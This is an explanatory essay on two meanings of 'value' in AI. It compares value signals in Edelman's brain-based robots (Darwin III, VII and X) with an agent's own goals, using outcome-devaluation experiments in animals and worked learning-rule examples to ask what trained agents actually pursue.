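# Learning signals and goals: two meanings of "value" in AI

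## What value, reward and goal mean, and the question between them

AI researchers use the word "value" in two main ways. In neurorobotics, which builds robots with simulated brains to study real brains, a value system is a built-in circuit that detects salient events and broadcasts a signal that strengthens or weakens connections while the robot learns. In AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, an agent's values are the things it pursues. Whether a system trained with a signal for something comes to pursue that thing depends on how learning works.

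Darwin VII is a robot that roams a pen with metal blocks on the floor. Blocks with stripes on top conduct electricity well, and the robot's gripper registers strong conductance as a good taste. Blocks with blobs conduct poorly and taste bad. The pairing is arbitrary. According to Edelman (2007), in *Learning in and from Brain-Based Devices*, the robot at first picks up both kinds equally and at random. Each tasting activates the value system, which changes the strength of connections in the simulated brain. Edelman reports that after about ten encounters, the robot responds to the blocks by sight alone, gripping the striped ones and backing away from the others more than 90% of the time.

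The trained robot might now want the signal itself, the burst of activity in its value system. It might instead want the taste that triggers the signal, or the stripes, which went with the taste in every encounter. Or it might want nothing and grip striped blocks out of habit. Its score of over 90% is equally consistent with all four possibilities. HPCwire (2000), in its coverage of the same line of robots, described the learning as "discovering what he likes", which implies that the robot likes something but doesn't specify what.

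### Reward, policy and credit

A learning signal is any quantity that changes how a learning procedure updates an agent's internal parameters. The output of Darwin VII's value system is one example; in Darwin VII, these parameters are the strengths of connections between simulated neurons. Reward is another example. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, reward is a number that arrives after the program acts, and the algorithm uses it to update the program.

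The updates change the policy. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Barto defines a policy as the rule by which an agent selects actions, giving a probability for each available action in every state. In these terms, Darwin VII began with a policy of gripping both kinds of block equally often and ended with a policy of gripping stripes and avoiding blobs. Each update is usually small. After a grip that earned reward, an algorithm might raise the probability of gripping in response to the same sight from 0.50 to 0.55. Many such updates add up to a new policy.

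A reward doesn't identify which of the agent's many recent decisions led to it. Credit assignment is the part of learning that determines which earlier computations or actions an outcome strengthens or weakens. Marvin Minsky described this difficulty as a dilemma in *Reinforcement and Reward*, a short chapter of *The Society of Mind*. Solving a hard problem usually takes several bad moves before a good one. A machine that reinforces only what it did in the last few moments before success can learn only problems with short solutions, but if it also reinforces earlier moves, it reinforces the bad ones too.

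The same difficulty applies to what the agent perceived. Darwin VII's striped blocks also emitted a 3.9 kHz tone, and the blobbed ones a 3.3 kHz tone. The stripes and the 3.9 kHz tone were both correlates of reward, features of the training situation that reliably accompanied it. The good taste alone does not determine how much credit each receives.

### Four senses of "value"

With these terms in hand it is possible to separate four things that people call value.

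The first is the value signal, the output of the value system. It occurs inside the machine and modulates synaptic change.

The value function comes from reinforcement learning. Sutton and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, define value as expected return, the total reward the agent can expect if it starts from a given point and follows a given policy. Since later rewards usually count for less, the formula has a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1:

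V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] = E[Σ γᵗrₜ]

Here s is the present state, rₜ is the reward t steps from now, and E is the average over any chance involved. Suppose a striped block is two steps away, its good taste counts as a reward of 1, no other reward is coming, and γ is 0.9. The value of the robot's present state is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81. One step closer, the value is 0.9. If the robot's policy leads it to complete the approach only half the time, the value at two steps away falls to 0.405. The value therefore depends on both the state and the policy, and an observer can calculate it whether or not anything in the robot's circuits corresponds to it.

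The designer's values are what the people who build a system want from it. Edelman's group wanted to find out how brains work, and it didn't matter to them whether a robot gripped striped objects.

The last term is the trained agent's own values, or goals. From here on, "goal" means what an agent steers toward across changed situations, including those where the learning signal is absent. The definition includes changed situations because almost any candidate will look like the agent's goal in the training situation.

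A single altered block shows how the four senses can differ. Suppose an experimenter paints stripes on a block that conducts poorly, and so tastes bad to the robot, and a bad taste counts as −1. If the robot will go on to grip the block, the value of standing two steps away is −0.81. The value signal may still fire when the robot sees the block, because in the trained robot stripes excite the value system even before gripping. The designers are content either way, because they learn something from whatever happens. We still don't know what the robot steers toward.

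### Selected by an outcome, or aiming at it

Darwin VII grips striped blocks because gripping them led to a good taste. This is true on all four hypotheses, but "because" is easy to misread. It can mean that good tastes in the past selected the behaviour, or that the robot aims at the taste and grips the blocks to get it.

Animal psychologists have argued over this distinction for more than a century. Edward Thorndike put cats in boxes that they could escape by pressing a lever or pulling a string, with food in view outside, and found that they escaped faster over time. As Blaisdell (2008) explains in *Cognitive Dimension of Operant Learning*, Thorndike's law of effect holds that good consequences strengthen the link between a situation and a response but form no part of what the animal learns. The cat learns to pull the string when it is in the box, without learning that pulling the string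 gets it out. On this view, the food determines which behaviour is strengthened, but the cat has no goal in pulling the string. Blaisdell remarks that, if the theory applied to a child, she should not be able to say why she lifts the lid of the cookie jar.

Edward Tolman thought that animals act on the outcomes they expect. In his laboratory, rats ran a maze for bran mash on nine trials and found a less attractive sunflower seed on the tenth. On the eleventh they ran more slowly, perhaps because they were disappointed. Blaisdell points out that studies of this type share a weakness, because Thorndike's mechanism could also explain the result. The seed could have slowed the rats by being a poorer reinforcer, with no expectation involved.

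Reinforcement learning also runs the two meanings together. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* proposes a "reward hypothesis" that everything "we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing the expected sum of reward. A course at Vanderbilt University (2019) teaches both that the reward signal defines the goal of the problem and that maximizing total reward is the agent's "sole objective". The first statement is a legitimate definition, because whoever sets up the problem may decide what counts as solving it. The second, if taken as a description of the trained agent, is an empirical claim that could be true of some agents and false of others. The alignment researcher Alex Turner has argued that it is not true by default.

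### Pulling the signal and its correlates apart

One way to find out what an agent aims at is to test it where the learning signal no longer occurs with the things that usually accompany it. Edelman's group did something close to this when they switched which pattern went with which taste, and the robots learned the new pairing. But the relearning doesn't show which hypothesis is right, because the value signal was active throughout and would have changed a habit as readily as a goal. The useful evidence is what the agent does after the situation changes but before the signal has had time to retrain it.

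A second robot, Darwin X, learned to find a platform that its camera could not see and that set off its value system only when the robot was directly above it. Edelman reports that after the experimenters removed the platform, the trained robot searched mainly where the platform had been. The signal had therefore changed the network in a way that guided the robot's movement even when the signal was absent. The experiment does not show whether that change amounts to "go to this place" or "find the platform, which is probably here", because both would send the robot to the same area.

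### The outcome-devaluation test

Research on animal learning offers a sharper test. Researchers train an animal to do something for a reward, make the reward unattractive in a different setting, then bring the animal back and see whether it still does the thing. *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981) reported the experiment that became the model for later ones, and *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior* (Perez and Dickinson, 2019) describes its design. Hungry rats pressed a lever for one type of pellet, sugar or grain, and received the other type whatever they did. The experimenters then took the lever away and made the rats ill after they ate one of the two types, until the rats refused it. Finally, they brought the lever back but gave no pellets of either type.

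Rats with an aversion to the pellet they had worked for pressed the lever less than rats with an aversion to the free one. Both groups had been ill and had developed an aversion to a food, so a general loss of appetite cannot explain the difference; it mattered which food the lever had produced. Because no pellets arrived during the test, the rats could not have learned then that pressing now led to something unpleasant. This closes the gap in Tolman's maze study. The rats must have already known that the lever gave that pellet and combined this knowledge with their new dislike. Perez and Dickinson define goal-directed action by this combination of a belief that the action causes an outcome and a desire for that outcome.

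If both groups had pressed equally, the natural interpretation would have been Thorndike's. On that view, the pellets had produced the behaviour, but it was no longer aimed at getting them, and perhaps never had been.

Robert Rescorla and Ruth Colwill made the test more specific in 1985, as Blaisdell recounts. Their rats learned to press a lever and pull a chain, one for sugar solution and the other for food pellets. After the experimenters paired one of the foods with a mild toxin, the rats cut back on the action that had earned that food but not on the other.

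So rats aim at food, at least sometimes. But the same reward for the same action can also produce a habit. *Choice and goal-directed behavior in preschool children* (Klossek, Yu and Dickinson, 2011) summarizes a 1982 study by Adams in which some rats made 100 rewarded lever presses and others made 500 before the food lost its appeal. In the test, only the rats that had made 100 presses responded to this change by pressing less.

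Besides the amount of training, the reward schedule also affects whether an animal keeps pressing for a devalued reward. Perez and Dickinson describe a 1983 experiment that compared two schedules. On a ratio schedule, every press has a fixed chance of producing food, so pressing twice as fast produces twice as much. On an interval schedule, food becomes available only after some time has passed, so beyond a certain speed, extra pressing produces no more food. The experimenters matched the two groups for the chance of reward per press. Devaluation reduced pressing in the ratio group but not in the interval group. Perez and Dickinson propose that an animal learns what its action produces to the extent that it experiences the rates of pressing and reward rising and falling together.

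Klossek and colleagues found something similar in 42 children aged three and four, who touched icons on a screen to see clips from two cartoons. When both icons had been on the screen together during training, the children later avoided the one for the cartoon they had seen too often. When the icons had appeared on separate trials, the children did not avoid it, although they had watched about as many clips. In all these cases, knowing the reward would not have been enough to predict whether the learner aimed at it.

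Reinforcement learning gives a mechanical account of how both results can arise. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* adapts the rat experiment for a simulated agent. Pressing a lever and then entering the food tray yields a reward of 1, and after devaluation the food is worth −1. An agent that has stored only the result of past learning, say 0.81 for standing in front of the lever, will keep pressing because nothing has revised that number since the devaluation. An agent that has stored which actions lead to which outcomes can recalculate the number as −0.81 and stop pressing. The two agents would behave identically before the devaluation.

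Persistence is harder to interpret than a change of behaviour. An animal that keeps pressing a lever may be acting from habit, or it may not yet know that it dislikes the food. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) reviews experiments in which making rats ill once after they drank sugar water reduced their lever pressing only if they had since tasted the sugar water again. Rescorla found an effect without the second taste, and Balleine and colleagues attribute the disagreement to how close the action is to the food in the chain of steps.

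The evidence that repetition produces habits is also much stronger for rats than for people. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) tried five times to produce habits in human volunteers through longer training and failed each time. Two of those attempts used the procedure from the one earlier study that had succeeded. The researchers add that a person who fails the test may have a strong habit or merely weak control over goals, and the test alone doesn't show which.

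For Darwin VII, the procedure would be roughly this. An experimenter would rewire the robot so that strong conductance counts as a bad taste, let it discover this on blocks with no pattern, then show it a striped block and record what it does before it can taste anything. If the robot approaches, either its goal was the stripes or it had no goal. The experimenter could tell which by putting the striped block where the old movements no longer reach it and seeing whether the robot finds another way. If the robot backs away, its goal was either the taste or the signal that the taste used to trigger. Telling these apart would require disconnecting the taste from the value system and letting the robot learn that too. The rat experiments leave this last question open as well, because illness spoils a food and the pleasure of eating it together, so a rat that stops pressing may have been working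 for either.

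## Value systems in neurorobotics: how they work and what the robots learned

Edelman's group programmed the simulated brains of their robots and published the wiring and learning rules, so a reader can work out what the value signal changed in each robot and can often predict how the robot would behave in tests like those on rats. Experimenters who study rats have to infer what a rat has learned from its behavior.

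### Value in the theory of neuronal group selection

The robots were based on a theory of the brain that Edelman first proposed in 1978. Edelman (1993), in *Neural Darwinism*, starts from two facts that he thinks cannot be explained if the brain is a computer. First, brains differ from one animal to another far more than the parts of any engineered machine could without causing it to fail. Second, the world is not already divided into labelled objects when a newborn animal encounters it.

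In Edelman's theory of neuronal group selection, this variation is the raw material for selection. Development produces many different neuronal groups in each region of the brain, with hundreds to thousands of strongly interconnected neurons in each group. Experience then strengthens some connections and weakens others, so that the groups that served the animal well respond more readily the next time. Edelman compares this with natural selection, though successful groups gain stronger connections rather than reproducing.

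This kind of selection needs a bias, because if connections strengthened whenever two groups of neurons fired together, an animal would learn its clumsy movements as thoroughly as its useful ones. Edelman proposed that evolution has given animals value systems, structures that respond from birth to a few kinds of event that mattered to their ancestors' survival. This response affects which connections change, without an outside teacher to measure the animal's errors or a program that lists the correct movements.

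Francis Crick was among the theory's critics. Edelman attributes Crick's objections to misconceptions about selection. The robots' learning rules work the same way regardless of who was right.

### "Seeing is better than not seeing"

Darwin III existed only as a computer simulation. It stayed in one place and had a single movable eye and a four-jointed arm with a sense of touch at the tip. Objects of various shapes moved at random across its field of view. With experience, it learned to follow the objects with its eye and reach for them with its arm.

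Edelman gives one of its built-in values as "seeing is better than not seeing". The simulation implements this apparent preference as a rule for changing synapses. When an object strongly stimulates the centre of the retina, the synapses that were active shortly before become stronger, because they may have helped produce the movement that brought the object into view.

If the eye jerks to the left and lands on an object, the connections that drove the jerk grow stronger, as do any others that were active at the time. A jerk to the right that finds nothing doesn't strengthen any connections. Over many jerks, the connections that regularly help to centre an object become stronger than those that were active by coincidence. This is a crude form of credit assignment based only on recency. The rule doesn't describe how to move an eye, and the simulated creature doesn't need to represent seeing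 as something worth having.

Edelman calls the values arbitrary. Each Darwin III has specific values, but its designers could have chosen others, just as evolution might have favoured other traits. In an interview for Web of Stories, he made the same point about the block-tasting robot, which treated high conductance as a good taste but could as well have been designed to prefer low conductance.

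Learning still depended on such values. Edelman reports that without the value networks, Darwin III's behaviour did not converge on anything. With them, no two copies behaved identically, because each began with different random activity, but all tended in the directions their values favoured. This comparison does not show whether a trained Darwin III aimed at seeing, because the copies without value networks never learned anything.

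Edelman's remark most relevant to goals is that categorization depends on value, but value does not explicitly specify it. His group showed Darwin III 55 objects, giving it eight trials with each, and it came to divide them into two classes. It responded to objects that were both striped and bumpy by flailing its arm, but did not do so for smooth or unstriped ones. A value rule about stimulation at the centre of the retina, for example, does not refer to bumps. The division also depended on what Darwin III could sense, what it did, and which objects it met.

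Edelman concedes that because his group designed both the nervous system and the objects, they might have unintentionally built in a bias towards the result. To reduce this risk, they moved to a real machine, a wheeled device about a metre high with a camera and a magnetic snout. They called its simulated nervous system Darwin IV. The device learned to collect coloured blocks and sort them by how much light they reflected. Its value signals came from the conductivity it sensed through its snout.

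Edelman writes that the robot did not sort blocks when the experimenters cut its value circuits or interfered with them. He does not specify whether they did this before or after training. If they did it before, the robot simply failed to learn. The result would be more interesting if a trained robot stopped sorting, because the value signal would then have been supporting the behaviour as well as training it.

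### How the value signal changes a connection

For Darwin VII, the supporting material to Edelman's 2007 article gives the rule exactly. The change in the strength of a connection is

Δc = V × [η × s × BCM(s) − ε × (c − c₀)]

Here c is the current strength of the connection and c₀ is its initial strength. The activity of the receiving unit, s, lies between 0 and 1, and η is the learning rate. The function BCM, named after Bienenstock, Cooper and Munro, is positive when the receiving unit's activity is above a threshold and negative when it is below. The threshold shifts with the unit's recent activity. The last term pulls the connection back towards its initial strength at a rate set by ε.

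The printed formula leaves out the activity of the sending unit. This is probably a mistake, because Edelman's accompanying text lists that activity among the things that govern the change, and his rule for value-independent connections includes it.

V is the value signal. It rises and falls over nine simulation cycles of about 200 milliseconds each, according to

V(d) = 1 + f(d) × [S + (d − 1) × V(d − 1)] / d

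where d counts the cycles since the value area became active, S is the average activity of that area, and f(d) takes the values 0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.7, 1, 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 in turn. If the value area stays fully active, with S = 1, then V starts at 1.1, climbs to about 3.4 on the sixth cycle, and is back to about 1.2 on the ninth. A little over a second after a taste, then, connections change more than three times as fast as they would with V at 1.

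V never falls below 1, so it cannot turn strengthening into weakening. Good and bad tastes both excite the same value area. The value signal in Darwin VII therefore marks that something important has happened, but not whether it was good. The robot distinguishes good from bad through fixed connections from the taste sensors to two motor areas, one of which triggers the appetitive response and the other the aversive response.

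A rule with a signed signal is easier to calculate with:

change = learning rate × sending activity × receiving activity × V

Edelman, Krichmar and Nitz (2008) give a rule of this form in *Mobile brain-based device having a simulated nervous system based on the hippocampus*, a patent that describes Darwin X. Their rule replaces V with a quantity that can be positive or negative. With a learning rate of 0.1, a sending unit with activity 0.8 and a receiving unit with activity 0.5, the connection gains 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.04 if V is 1 and loses 0.04 if V is −1. If V is 0, the connection doesn't change, however active the two units are.

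Suppose a second sending unit responds to a tone and has an activity of 0.4. With V at 1, its connection gains 0.02, while a connection from a silent unit gains nothing. All three connections receive the same V, and the activity of the units determines how much each one changes. The policy-gradient update in reinforcement learning also combines a shared signal with a separate factor for each connection. If the good-tasting blocks had been marked with spots, the same signal would have strengthened connections from units that respond to spots.

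### What Darwin VII learned

According to Edelman, Darwin VII's nervous system has about 20,000 neuronal units and 450,000 connections. Each unit represents roughly a hundred real neurons. Much of the robot's behaviour is built in. It drives forward by default, backs away from walls, steers towards bright objects, and closes its gripper on anything that enters it. Training mainly changed what triggered its appetitive and aversive responses.

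The two motor areas compete, and when one is more active than the other by 0.3, the robot makes the corresponding response. At first, only taste is strong enough to produce this difference. When the robot grips a striped block, the stripes activate a higher visual area, the good taste excites the appetitive motor area, and the value signal rises. The connections from the visual area to the appetitive motor area therefore grow stronger. The same process links the sight of blobs to the aversive area. After enough tastings, the sight of a block alone produces the difference of 0.3.

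The researchers trained seven "subjects", which shared one body but started with different random connections. The score of over 90% was for the seven as a group, after ten encounters with each kind of block. Krichmar (2002), in *Machine Psychology*, reports that the individuals developed similar responses through highly individual patterns of synaptic change, as one would expect from a theory of selection from varied circuits. Nobody could therefore identify what the robots had in common by looking for one particular strengthened connection.

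Habit is the explanation of Darwin VII's behaviour that best fits its circuit. The sight of stripes acts directly on the motor area, much like the stimulus-response links Thorndike proposed to explain how his cats learned. The published wiring contains no step in which the robot predicts how the block will taste and then decides whether to seek that taste.

In the devaluation test, Darwin VII would therefore probably still go to grip a striped block, as a heavily trained rat keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants. If the robot discovered on plain blocks that strong conductance now tastes bad, its connections from the sight of stripes to the appetitive area would stay largely the same. However, plain and striped blocks might excite some of the same visual units, in which case the experience with plain blocks could slightly weaken the response to stripes.

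To tell whether the robot has a habit or a goal of reaching stripes, an experimenter would have to add an obstacle as well as move the block, because the built-in steering reflex brings the robot to any bright object it can see. If the robot went round the obstacle more readily for stripes than for other things, that would suggest a goal.

The idea that Darwin VII wants its own value signal fits the evidence less well. Bad tastes also excite the value area, so a robot that sought this activity would have reason to grip the blobbed blocks too, but Darwin VII backs away from them. This argument depends on knowing the robot's wiring, because someone who saw only its behaviour would naturally assume that only good tastes produced the signal. The argument would be weaker if the value area responded much more strongly to good tastes than to bad ones.

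The wiring also shows how a habit could reverse after the group swapped the tastes of the two patterns. When a robot gripped a striped block, its aversive area would be active while it saw the stripes, and the rule would begin to link the two. The robot could therefore reverse its behaviour gradually, one tasting at a time. On this account, it would be more surprising if a single bad striped block caused a sudden reversal and also changed the robot's response to blobs before it had tasted a blob-patterned block since the swap.

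### Darwin X and the missing platform

Krichmar, Nitz and colleagues built Darwin X, described in *Characterizing functional hippocampal pathways in a brain-based device* (2005), to solve a spatial memory task. The task was a dry version of a maze in which rats swim through milky water until they find a hidden platform. The robot's simulated nervous system had about 90,000 units and 1.4 million connections, and it included a hippocampus, the part of the brain that animals need for this kind of navigation. Coloured paper on the walls served as landmarks. The platform was a disc of reflective black paper, which the robot detected with a downward-facing infrared sensor.

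The value area of Darwin X starts out responding to the platform and to walls. As the robot learns, units in the hippocampus that are active at particular places come to excite the value area too. Its activity then works as a running prediction of reward, an estimate of the value function, and what changes the connections is the error or change in this prediction. In the supporting material, Edelman gives three cases:

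- over the platform: TD = R⁺ − S(t − τ)
- close to a wall: TD = S(t − τ) − R⁻
- anywhere else: TD = S(t) − S(t − τ)

TD stands for temporal difference. S(t) is the current activity of the value area, and S(t − τ) is its activity 13 cycles (about 2.6 seconds) earlier. R⁺ is 1 over the platform, and R⁻ is 1 near a wall.

Suppose early in training S is 0.2 just before the robot finds the platform. TD is then 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and the connections that were active become much stronger. Once the robot has learned the place, S might be 0.9 on arrival, so TD is only 0.1. Most of the learning now happens on the way. A heading that raises S from 0.3 to 0.5 has a TD of 0.2 and gains strength, while one that lowers S from 0.5 to 0.3 has a TD of −0.2 and loses strength.

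Learning could be fast. Edelman and colleagues list a learning rate of 0.05 and starting strengths between 0.01 and 0.02 for the connections from place units to the motor area. By the simple product rule, activities of 0.8 and 0.5 with a TD of 1 would add 0.02 in one cycle, at least doubling the connection's strength.

Only two pathways depended on value in this way, one from the place units to the value area and the other from the place units to the motor area that governs heading. Connections inside the hippocampus also changed with experience, but by correlation alone. The robot would have learned to tell parts of the room apart even without the platform, and the value signal affected how it used that knowledge.

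To choose a direction, the robot turns to face three headings 60 degrees apart, pauses at each, and records the average activity of the motor area. It then picks a heading at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(40 × activity). If the three activities are 0.10, 0.15 and 0.05, the probabilities are about 12%, 87% and 2%, so a small difference in connection strength can determine where the robot goes.

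Nine subjects each made 16 training trials. The median time to find the platform fell from 532 seconds over the first four trials to 224 seconds over the last four. In the test without the platform, seven trained subjects moved around for about 17 minutes. On average they spent half their time in the quarter of the room where the platform had been, compared with the 25% expected if they had wandered evenly. A subject that Edelman and colleagues describe as average spent 46% of its time there, and a better one spent 85%.

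The result rules out a simple habit, a fixed series of movements that ends when the platform appears, because such a series would not keep bringing the robot back to the same area. The robot could still have learned a more flexible habit, with a preferred heading for each place. Similarly, someone who always turns left at the church and right at the bridge can reach the market from many parts of town without thinking of the market.

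The robot's training began from four fixed positions, and the late trials used the same four. This makes them a weak test of Edelman's claim that the trained robot could go straight to the platform from any starting point, which would suggest that it had learned more than a few routes. A better test would start the robot in a part of the room it had rarely visited, or block its usual path with a new wall. If the robot had learned only which way to head from each place, that would help it only in places where it had already learned a heading.

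The wiring also favours place-seeking over platform-seeking. The platform sensor connects to the value area but not to the motor area, so the robot chooses a heading using neural activity that reflects where it is and which way it faces.

The learning rule may also help keep the robot searching. With the platform gone, TD is the change in S. If S rises from 0.5 to 0.9 as the robot nears the old spot, TD is 0.4, and the headings that led there become stronger, although the robot finds nothing. When the robot leaves and S falls back to 0.5, TD is −0.4, and the headings that took it away become weaker. The rule has no term for an expected platform that fails to appear. So if the experimenters left learning switched on during the test, the robot's continued searching is poor evidence that it believed the platform was still there.

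The value signal in Darwin X changes the robot's later behavior by changing connections, but it has no direct influence on the heading the robot is choosing now, since the patent lists no connections from the value area to the motor area. Place units do excite the value area in the trained robot, with or without a platform, so it remains possible that the robot goes to the old spot for the activity that arises there. But if an experimenter disconnected the value area after training, the robot should still head for the old spot, at least until other changes wore the learning away. After the same change, a robot that compared headings by how much value activity it expected from each would lose its way.

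Critics within robotics have questioned whether a value signal can specify a goal, and these circuits give them some support. In both robots, the signal produced lasting connections from a sight or a place to a movement. The taste and the platform explain how those connections arose, but neither robot needs to use a representation of the taste or the platform to act.

### Innate and acquired value

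Innate value is a value system's response to cues its designers built it to detect, such as Darwin VII's response to taste and Darwin X's response to its platform sensor. Acquired value is the same system's response to cues that were neutral before learning.

Darwin VII can acquire value because its visual and auditory areas have modifiable connections to the value area as well as to the motor areas. Suppose, under the simple rule, that the connection to the value area from a unit that responds to stripes starts at 0.02. At each tasting, the stripes unit has an activity of 0.8, the taste drives the value area to 0.5, V is 1 and the learning rate is 0.1. The connection therefore gains 0.04 each time and reaches 0.42 after ten tastings. The sight of stripes, without any taste, now sends the value area an input of 0.42 × 0.8, or about 0.34.

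Once stripes have acquired value, a stimulus paired with them can acquire it too. Suppose the robot hears a new sound whenever it sees a striped block that is out of reach. The robot tastes nothing, but the stripes bring the value area to an activity of about 0.34. If the unit for the sound has an activity of 0.8, its connection to the value area gains 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.34 × 1, or about 0.03, each time. The sound thus acquires value without ever being paired with a taste. Psychologists call this second-order conditioning, and Krichmar lists it among the kinds of learning for which Darwin VII suggested a neural mechanism.

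In *Value-dependent selection in the brain*, Friston, Tononi and colleagues (1994) had already demonstrated such learning in a simulated nervous system. They made the inputs to the value system modifiable, and the model then learned by second-order conditioning, without direct positive reinforcement.

Acquired value makes credit assignment easier. A taste arrives only after the robot has found, approached and gripped a block, and by then many other units have been active. If the value system responds as soon as the robot sees the stripes, the signal arrives closer to the movements that brought them into view. Darwin X relies on this throughout because its platform sensor responds only at the end of a journey. The learned rise in S strengthens the right headings along the way.

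The drawback is that the designers no longer fully control what triggers the learning signal. They specified taste, but after training, stripes also excite the value area, and with slightly different blocks it would have been some other pattern. The robot's later learning then depends partly on stripes, which are only a correlate of reward, even when they no longer go with a good taste, until further experience corrects the connection.

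Acquired value determines which later events will change the robot's connections, but what the robot steers towards depends on the connections that drive its movements. Something can therefore acquire value without becoming a goal. Value and steering usually develop together because the same experiences shape both, but they depend on separate pathways. An experimenter could cut one pathway and leave the other, and the two can change at different speeds. In Darwin X, the learning rate from place units to the value area is 0.005, a tenth of the rate from place units to the motor area.

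### Novelty, interest and competence

Some roboticists have built value systems whose signals depend on the robot's own history of learning, rather than on something like food or a platform. A novelty signal is strong for things the robot has rarely encountered. An interest signal is strongest for things somewhat new to it, and a competence signal depends on how well the robot is learning to do something. Merrick (2010), in *A Comparative Study of Value Systems for Self-Motivated Exploration and Learning by Robots*, compared such signals on a Lego robot and found that they produced different patterns of exploration.

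Even when such signals are innate, what triggers them changes with the robot's experience. A good taste excites Darwin VII's value system no matter how many striped blocks the robot has already gripped. Under a novelty signal, the first striped block might strengthen the robot's tendency to approach, while the fiftieth would do almost nothing. The designer could know the signal's exact formula and still be unable to list what the robot will learn to approach, because that depends on what it meets and in what order.

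## Criticism from within robotics: whether a value signal can specify a goal

Some roboticists came to treat Edelman's value system as a part that every learning robot needs. Rolf Pfeifer and Christian Scheier argued for this in a 1999 textbook, *Understanding Intelligence*. They wrote that an autonomous agent must have "a means of 'judging' what is good for it and what is not", and that its value system provides one. Rohde and Di Paolo quote the passage to dispute it in *“Value Signals” and Adaptation* (2006).

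Pfeifer, Iida and Bongard (2005), in *New Robotics*, later listed value among their principles for designing robots. In their account, value explains why an agent does anything at all. It also registers whether an action was good or bad, which makes the agent more or less likely to repeat it. Edelman's robots show that a circuit can serve one of these functions without the other. Darwin X's value signal changes connections but does not drive the wheels. Darwin VII's signal does not even distinguish good tastes from bad, since both raise it. *Developmental robotics* (Lungarella, Metta and colleagues, 2003), a survey that Pfeifer co-wrote, gives a more modest description that fits Darwin VII better, in which value systems mediate the salience of events and modulate learning.

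Pfeifer and Scheier admitted, in a passage Rohde and Di Paolo also quote, that designers face a trade-off. A very specific value system leaves little room for flexible behaviour, and a very general one constrains behaviour too little. If designers want a robot to handle objects, a signal that fires only when the hand closes on a block from above will teach one kind of grasp. A signal that fires whenever something moves at the robot's touch will strengthen grasping, but also pushing, kicking and knocking things over. To make the signal specify one outcome, the designers have to write most of that outcome into it.

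### Rutkowska's "ghost in the machine"

In *Computation, Dynamics and Sensory-Motor Development*, the developmental psychologist Julie Rutkowska (1996) asked whether the value schemes used by Edelman's group were a vestigial "ghost in the machine". The phrase is the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's, for the idea of a mind that sits inside a body and directs it. Edelman wanted to explain how organized behaviour develops without an inner director, but Rutkowska suspected that his account still contained a trace of one.

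Rutkowska's main example is the simulated creature Darwin III learning to reach. Its value scheme counts the hand being near an object as good. She objects that this is an observer's description of the task, which the designers have built into the creature as a working part. Like the explicit goals of classical AI programs, the value scheme supplies a "stop rule" that specifies the end state in advance, but unlike them it plays no part in selecting or planning movements. On her account, then, the scheme contains the designers' goal for the creature, but this need not be the creature's goal, since the scheme does not steer the arm.

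Edelman's group attributed the value schemes to evolution. Rutkowska calls this buck passing because it leaves unexplained how a value scheme evolves, and because the more evolution settles beforehand, the less the individual's own history can explain.

Rutkowska also doubts that Darwin III acquires very much. Chicks peck inaccurately at first, and over a couple of weeks their pecks converge on the grain. When chicks wear prisms that shift their view sideways, their pecks still converge, but to one side of the grain. Practice seems to refine a coordination that the chicks already had, and she finds Darwin III's training records similar. Shifting Darwin III's view in the same way could test whether it differs from the chicks, which never corrected for the shift. If its value scheme responds to the real distance between hand and object, it should still learn to reach the right place.

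Rutkowska's most practical complaint concerns a real robot that Scheier and Pfeifer built in 1995. It learned to distinguish objects it could grasp, objects it could push and objects it should ignore, but grasping and pushing each needed its own value scheme. Human infants also slap and shake things. The robot could physically do both, and might do so by accident, but it had no value scheme to strengthen those movements. Rutkowska doubts that infants have a value scheme for every behaviour they develop.

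A defender of value signals could point to the novelty signals that Merrick compared. If slapping a block makes an unfamiliar noise, a novelty signal will strengthen slapping, although no designer thought of it. But the designers then no longer decide what the robot learns, which puts them at the general end of Pfeifer and Scheier's trade-off.

### An agent that estimates its own success

Rutkowska assumed that the value scheme would keep responding as its designers intended. Marieke Rohde and Ezequiel Di Paolo, also at the University of Sussex, built a simulation in which it stopped doing so.

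Their agent is a disc four units across, on two wheels. Lights appear one at a time, 40 to 120 units away, and the agent has to reach each one. It has two light sensors, one pointing 60 degrees to the left and one 60 degrees to the right. Each sensor is either on or off, so there are only four possible readings at any moment, and none indicates how far away the light is.

An evolutionary algorithm designed the agent's neural network by repeatedly keeping the best third of a population of 30 and varying them. Besides steering, each network had to produce a number E that estimated how well the agent was doing. The score was

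F = F_D × F_E + 0.001 × F_D

F_D measures light-seeking, mainly as the fraction of the original distance to the light that the agent has closed, averaged over time. F_E measures how closely E and its rate of change follow the agent's actual progress, and it is zero if E does no better than a constant guess. An agent with an F_D of 0.6 and an F_E of zero scores 0.0006. If F_E rises to 0.5, the score rises to about 0.3. The small second term lets evolution improve steering before any network has a usable estimate.

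Rohde and Di Paolo analyse one evolved agent in detail, chosen for its simplicity and because it used the commonest strategy. Its network has no memory to speak of, so the present reading determines both what it does and what it estimates:

| Sensors that detect light | Movement | Estimate E |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Slowly forward, turning slightly right | About 0 |
| Right only | Sharper turn to the right | About 0 |
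| Both | Almost straight, drifting right | About 0.5 |
| Left only | Turn to the left | About 0.8 |

E follows the agent's progress very well because of how the agent moves, even though "left sensor on, right sensor off" makes no obvious sense as a standard of success. When a light appears, the agent turns right until its left sensor detects the light, and that sensor then stays on. During the approach, the agent drifts right until the light leaves the right sensor's range, turns left to bring it back, and drifts again. At the light, the agent circles anticlockwise, keeping the light on its left.

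The straight stretches get shorter as the agent gets closer to the light, so the right sensor is off more of the time. If both sensors are on 90% of the time early in the approach, E averages 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.53. If that share falls to 60% nearer the light, the average rises to 0.62, and it reaches 0.8 once the agent is circling. The estimator's only information about distance comes from how the agent's habitual way of moving affects the readings.

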